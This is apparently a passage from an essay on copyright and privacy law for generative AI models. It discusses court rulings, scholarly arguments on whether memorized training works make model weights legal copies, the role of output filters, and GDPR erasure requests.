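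The factual findings in the London and Munich rulings are compatible, although news reports presented the rulings as opposites and they may conflict on the law. In Munich, GEMA showed the court matching outputs and asked it to infer that the model stored the works. In London, Getty's legal argument was designed to succeed even if the model stored no copies. The London ruling is therefore weak evidence about what a determined search of Stable Diffusion would find. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* notes that researchers had already extracted some training images from Stable Diffusion.

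Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's former chief executive, described Stable Diffusion in 2022 as two billion images squeezed into a file of two to four gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image, far too little for a photograph, so the model can't contain copies of most of its training images. It can still contain copies of a few, and a judge can't tell from the average space per image whether it does.

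Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. *Getty vs Stability AI copyright ruling UK* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that the judge who granted permission saw "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, but the appeal is about the meaning of "infringing copy", so it is unlikely to produce new evidence about the weights. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that even a win for Getty might cover only the model version downloaded in the UK. The web version runs on servers abroad, so it could remain legal even with identical weights.

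### Filters and missing outputs in California

Two American rulings from June 2025 gave more weight to what users could obtain. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by book authors, Judge William Alsup assumed, as the authors contended, that Anthropic's models had memorized their books almost verbatim. He still held that the training was fair use, the American exception for some unlicensed copying. Anthropic used software to filter requests and answers between the model and the public, and the authors did not allege that any infringing copy had reached a user. Alsup wrote that the case would have been different if one had.

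The filter was important to that result, but nobody tested it in court. Alsup could rely on it because the authors hadn't disputed that it worked. Within three months of his ruling, Ahmed and colleagues had begun the tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel. Their result shows that the absence of an allegation is weak evidence that a filter works. It doesn't show that the filter failed for the authors' books, because the novel was not part of the suit. Alsup also didn't find that the models had memorized anything; he only assumed it for the sake of argument.

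In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days later, the parties' experts had tried to make Meta's Llama models recite the plaintiffs' books. They got no more than about 50 words from any book, even with prompts designed for the purpose. Meta had also trained the models to avoid such output. Judge Vince Chhabria concluded that Llama could not produce enough of the books to matter. He ruled for Meta on fair use, but emphasised that the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books.

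Later research partly supports that finding. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Mark Lemley, a copyright scholar at Stanford, and A. Feder Cooper, who also worked on the studies of extracting books, tried their method on *Sandman Slim*, a novel by the lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey. Given the first few sentences, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a plausible story of its own. It named the main character, whom the prompt had not mentioned, but did not reproduce the book. Meta had certainly trained on the novel, so the result also shows that training on a book does not prove that a model memorized it.

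The finding looks less secure for another plaintiff, Ta-Nehisi Coates. Writers Bloc, a newsletter from a company that sells copyright tracking, reports that the same research recovered over 10,000 words of his work. If so, the 50-word limit reflected the experts' tests more than the model. A civil court normally decides what is more likely than not from the evidence the parties bring, and it can't wait for a better method. Its findings also cover only the works and model versions in the suit. The Munich ruling, for instance, concerned nine songs and two OpenAI models, so it provides no direct evidence about other songs.

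In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a suit by music publishers over song lyrics, the parties reached an agreement about guardrails, so the court made no finding on them. Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and to apply them to new models, and the publishers could report failures. The court approved the agreement in January 2025, and in March it refused to stop Anthropic from training on the lyrics while the case went on. The agreement shows that both sides thought outputs could be controlled well enough for the time being. It did not settle whether Claude's weights contained the lyrics, and by the summer of 2026 no American court had decided whether a model is a copy of a work it has memorized.

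### What developers say about stored copies

In an earlier brief in the same case, Anthropic wrote that Claude uses "statistical correlations" drawn from its training texts, and that its parameters store these correlations and "not the texts of the training data". Anthropic also conceded that Claude occasionally reproduces some texts, particularly those whose duplicates had not been removed before training, and called this a bug. In January 2024, OpenAI responded to The New York Times' lawsuit by also calling regurgitation "a rare bug" and accusing the newspaper of manipulating prompts.

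Cooper and Grimmelmann quote these statements and argue that they conflict less than the companies might wish. A correlation can be so specific that it amounts to a copy. If a model almost always continues the first half of a newspaper article with the second, the text is recoverable even if the relationship is called statistical. They conclude that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it, as American copyright law uses the term.

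Their legal argument starts with familiar files. A PDF is a copy even though nobody can read it by looking at its bytes, because the law counts anything from which a person can perceive the work "with the aid of a machine or device". In 1908 the US Supreme Court held that the perforated paper rolls for player pianos were not copies of the music, since people couldn't read them as they read sheet music. Congress brought the rolls under copyright the following year.

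Software opens a PDF the same way every time and needs no further information, but a model's user may have to find the right prompt, and nobody can list everything the weights contain. This difference is harder to dismiss than others. Cooper and Grimmelmann accept it but reply that the test under the statute is whether someone can get the work out, and that no index is required. Their reply is persuasive for a novel that comes out whole after a few opening words, but less so for a passage that appears once in a thousand attempts.

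They also reject a comparison between AI models and video recorders. The US Supreme Court refused in 1984 to hold Sony liable for what people taped, because the company's recorders also had substantial lawful uses. But a recorder works equally well for any film, while a model reproduces only the works it has memorized. They say the claim that ordinary users don't ask for copied text could be true, but that the companies hold most of the data needed to check it.

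Guardrails affect whether a copy leaves the system, which may matter for fair use. Cooper and Grimmelmann say that a company that defends its copying as internal has to keep it internal. A filter can help with that defence, but it does not change the model's status as a copy.

### Ease of extraction as a legal test

Lemley and Cooper predict in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that courts will be more selective and find a copy in a model only if extracting the work is straightforward. American law requires a copy to be stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce the work. Earlier technologies gave the same result each time, but a model may give the text on one attempt and something else on the next. Under the test they predict, Llama 3.1 70B contains *Harry Potter*, but a model that needs a thousand attempts to produce a paragraph probably doesn't contain it.

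Writers Bloc presents this as a forecast and calls the result unsatisfying as policy. The test doesn't clearly favor developers, because if a model does contain a copy, everyone who downloads the model makes another. The paper favors a law that would apply only when a person sees the work. Lemley discloses that he used to represent defendants in several of these cases, including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, though he had no clients by July 2026.

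Under the forecast, a guardrail could change the legal answer. Suppose the invented chatbot company's model recites Ilse Varnholt's opening page on every second attempt, and an output filter blocks it each time. The page is easy to extract from the model without the filter, but a customer who can't get past the filter can't extract it. If the court tests the filtered system, the company can make an infringing model lawful overnight by adding a filter, without changing the weights.

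American law defines a copy as a material object, which here is the storage device holding the model's weights. The filter is a separate program. A book in a locked safe is still a copy, and the lock only affects who can read it. Testing the guarded system does have some merit, because customers can't use anything else, the author loses little if no one can read her text, and companies would have a reason to build better filters. But it would give two answers for one file whenever a company sells the same model with and without a filter. Anthropic, for example, sells the same model with different safeguards as Fable and Mythos.

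It seems better to test the model without its guardrails when deciding whether a copy exists, and the guarded system when deciding whether the public received one. The Munich court separated the two questions in much this way. To prove a copy exists, an author would need access to the weights, or at least to the unfiltered model, and would usually have to seek it through the court.

Testing the bare model may not reveal whether it still contains a book's text, because trained refusal is in the weights. Liu and colleagues found with Llama that instruction training can hide a book's text without removing it. A court using Lemley and Cooper's test could reasonably find that the hidden text is not easy to extract, and therefore that the model contains no copy. That ruling would be about the effort needed to extract the text, so a company could not honestly cite it as proof that it had removed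 the book.

Effort also changes over time. A thousand attempts would be tedious for a person but might take a script a few minutes. Lemley and Cooper stress that new methods keep revealing text that older ones missed. Under their test, a model could become a copy years after training because someone published a better way to search it.

### Erasure requests and name filters

Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, lets people require an organisation to erase their personal data in some cases, such as when it has processed the data unlawfully or no longer needs them. There are exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. The duty to erase applies to data the organisation holds, even if it never shows them to anyone.

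Regulators have disagreed about whether a language model holds personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that such models don't store it, and that people's rights therefore apply to the system's inputs and outputs. On that view, an output filter might meet much of the company's obligation. In an opinion that December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, rejected a general exemption for models trained on personal data. The Board would treat a model as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining someone's data from it is insignificant, whether by deliberate extraction or ordinary questions. The Board's test resembles Lemley and Cooper's but has a much lower threshold.

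There seems to be no published ruling that accepts a name filter as erasure under Article 17. The privacy group noyb challenged the idea in a 2024 complaint for a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date, and could block answers to prompts containing his name only by blocking everything about him. That would hide accurate facts about a public figure along with the false date.

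The best precedent for a name filter comes from search engines. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held that Google could be required to remove certain links from the results for a person's name, even if the web pages stayed online. European law can therefore accept a remedy that makes information harder to find without destroying it. But those pages belonged to other publishers, and a search for different words could still lead to them. An AI company controls its own weights, so it has less reason to say that someone else is responsible for the underlying data. A name filter also requires the company to keep a list containing the person's name, and that entry is itself personal data.
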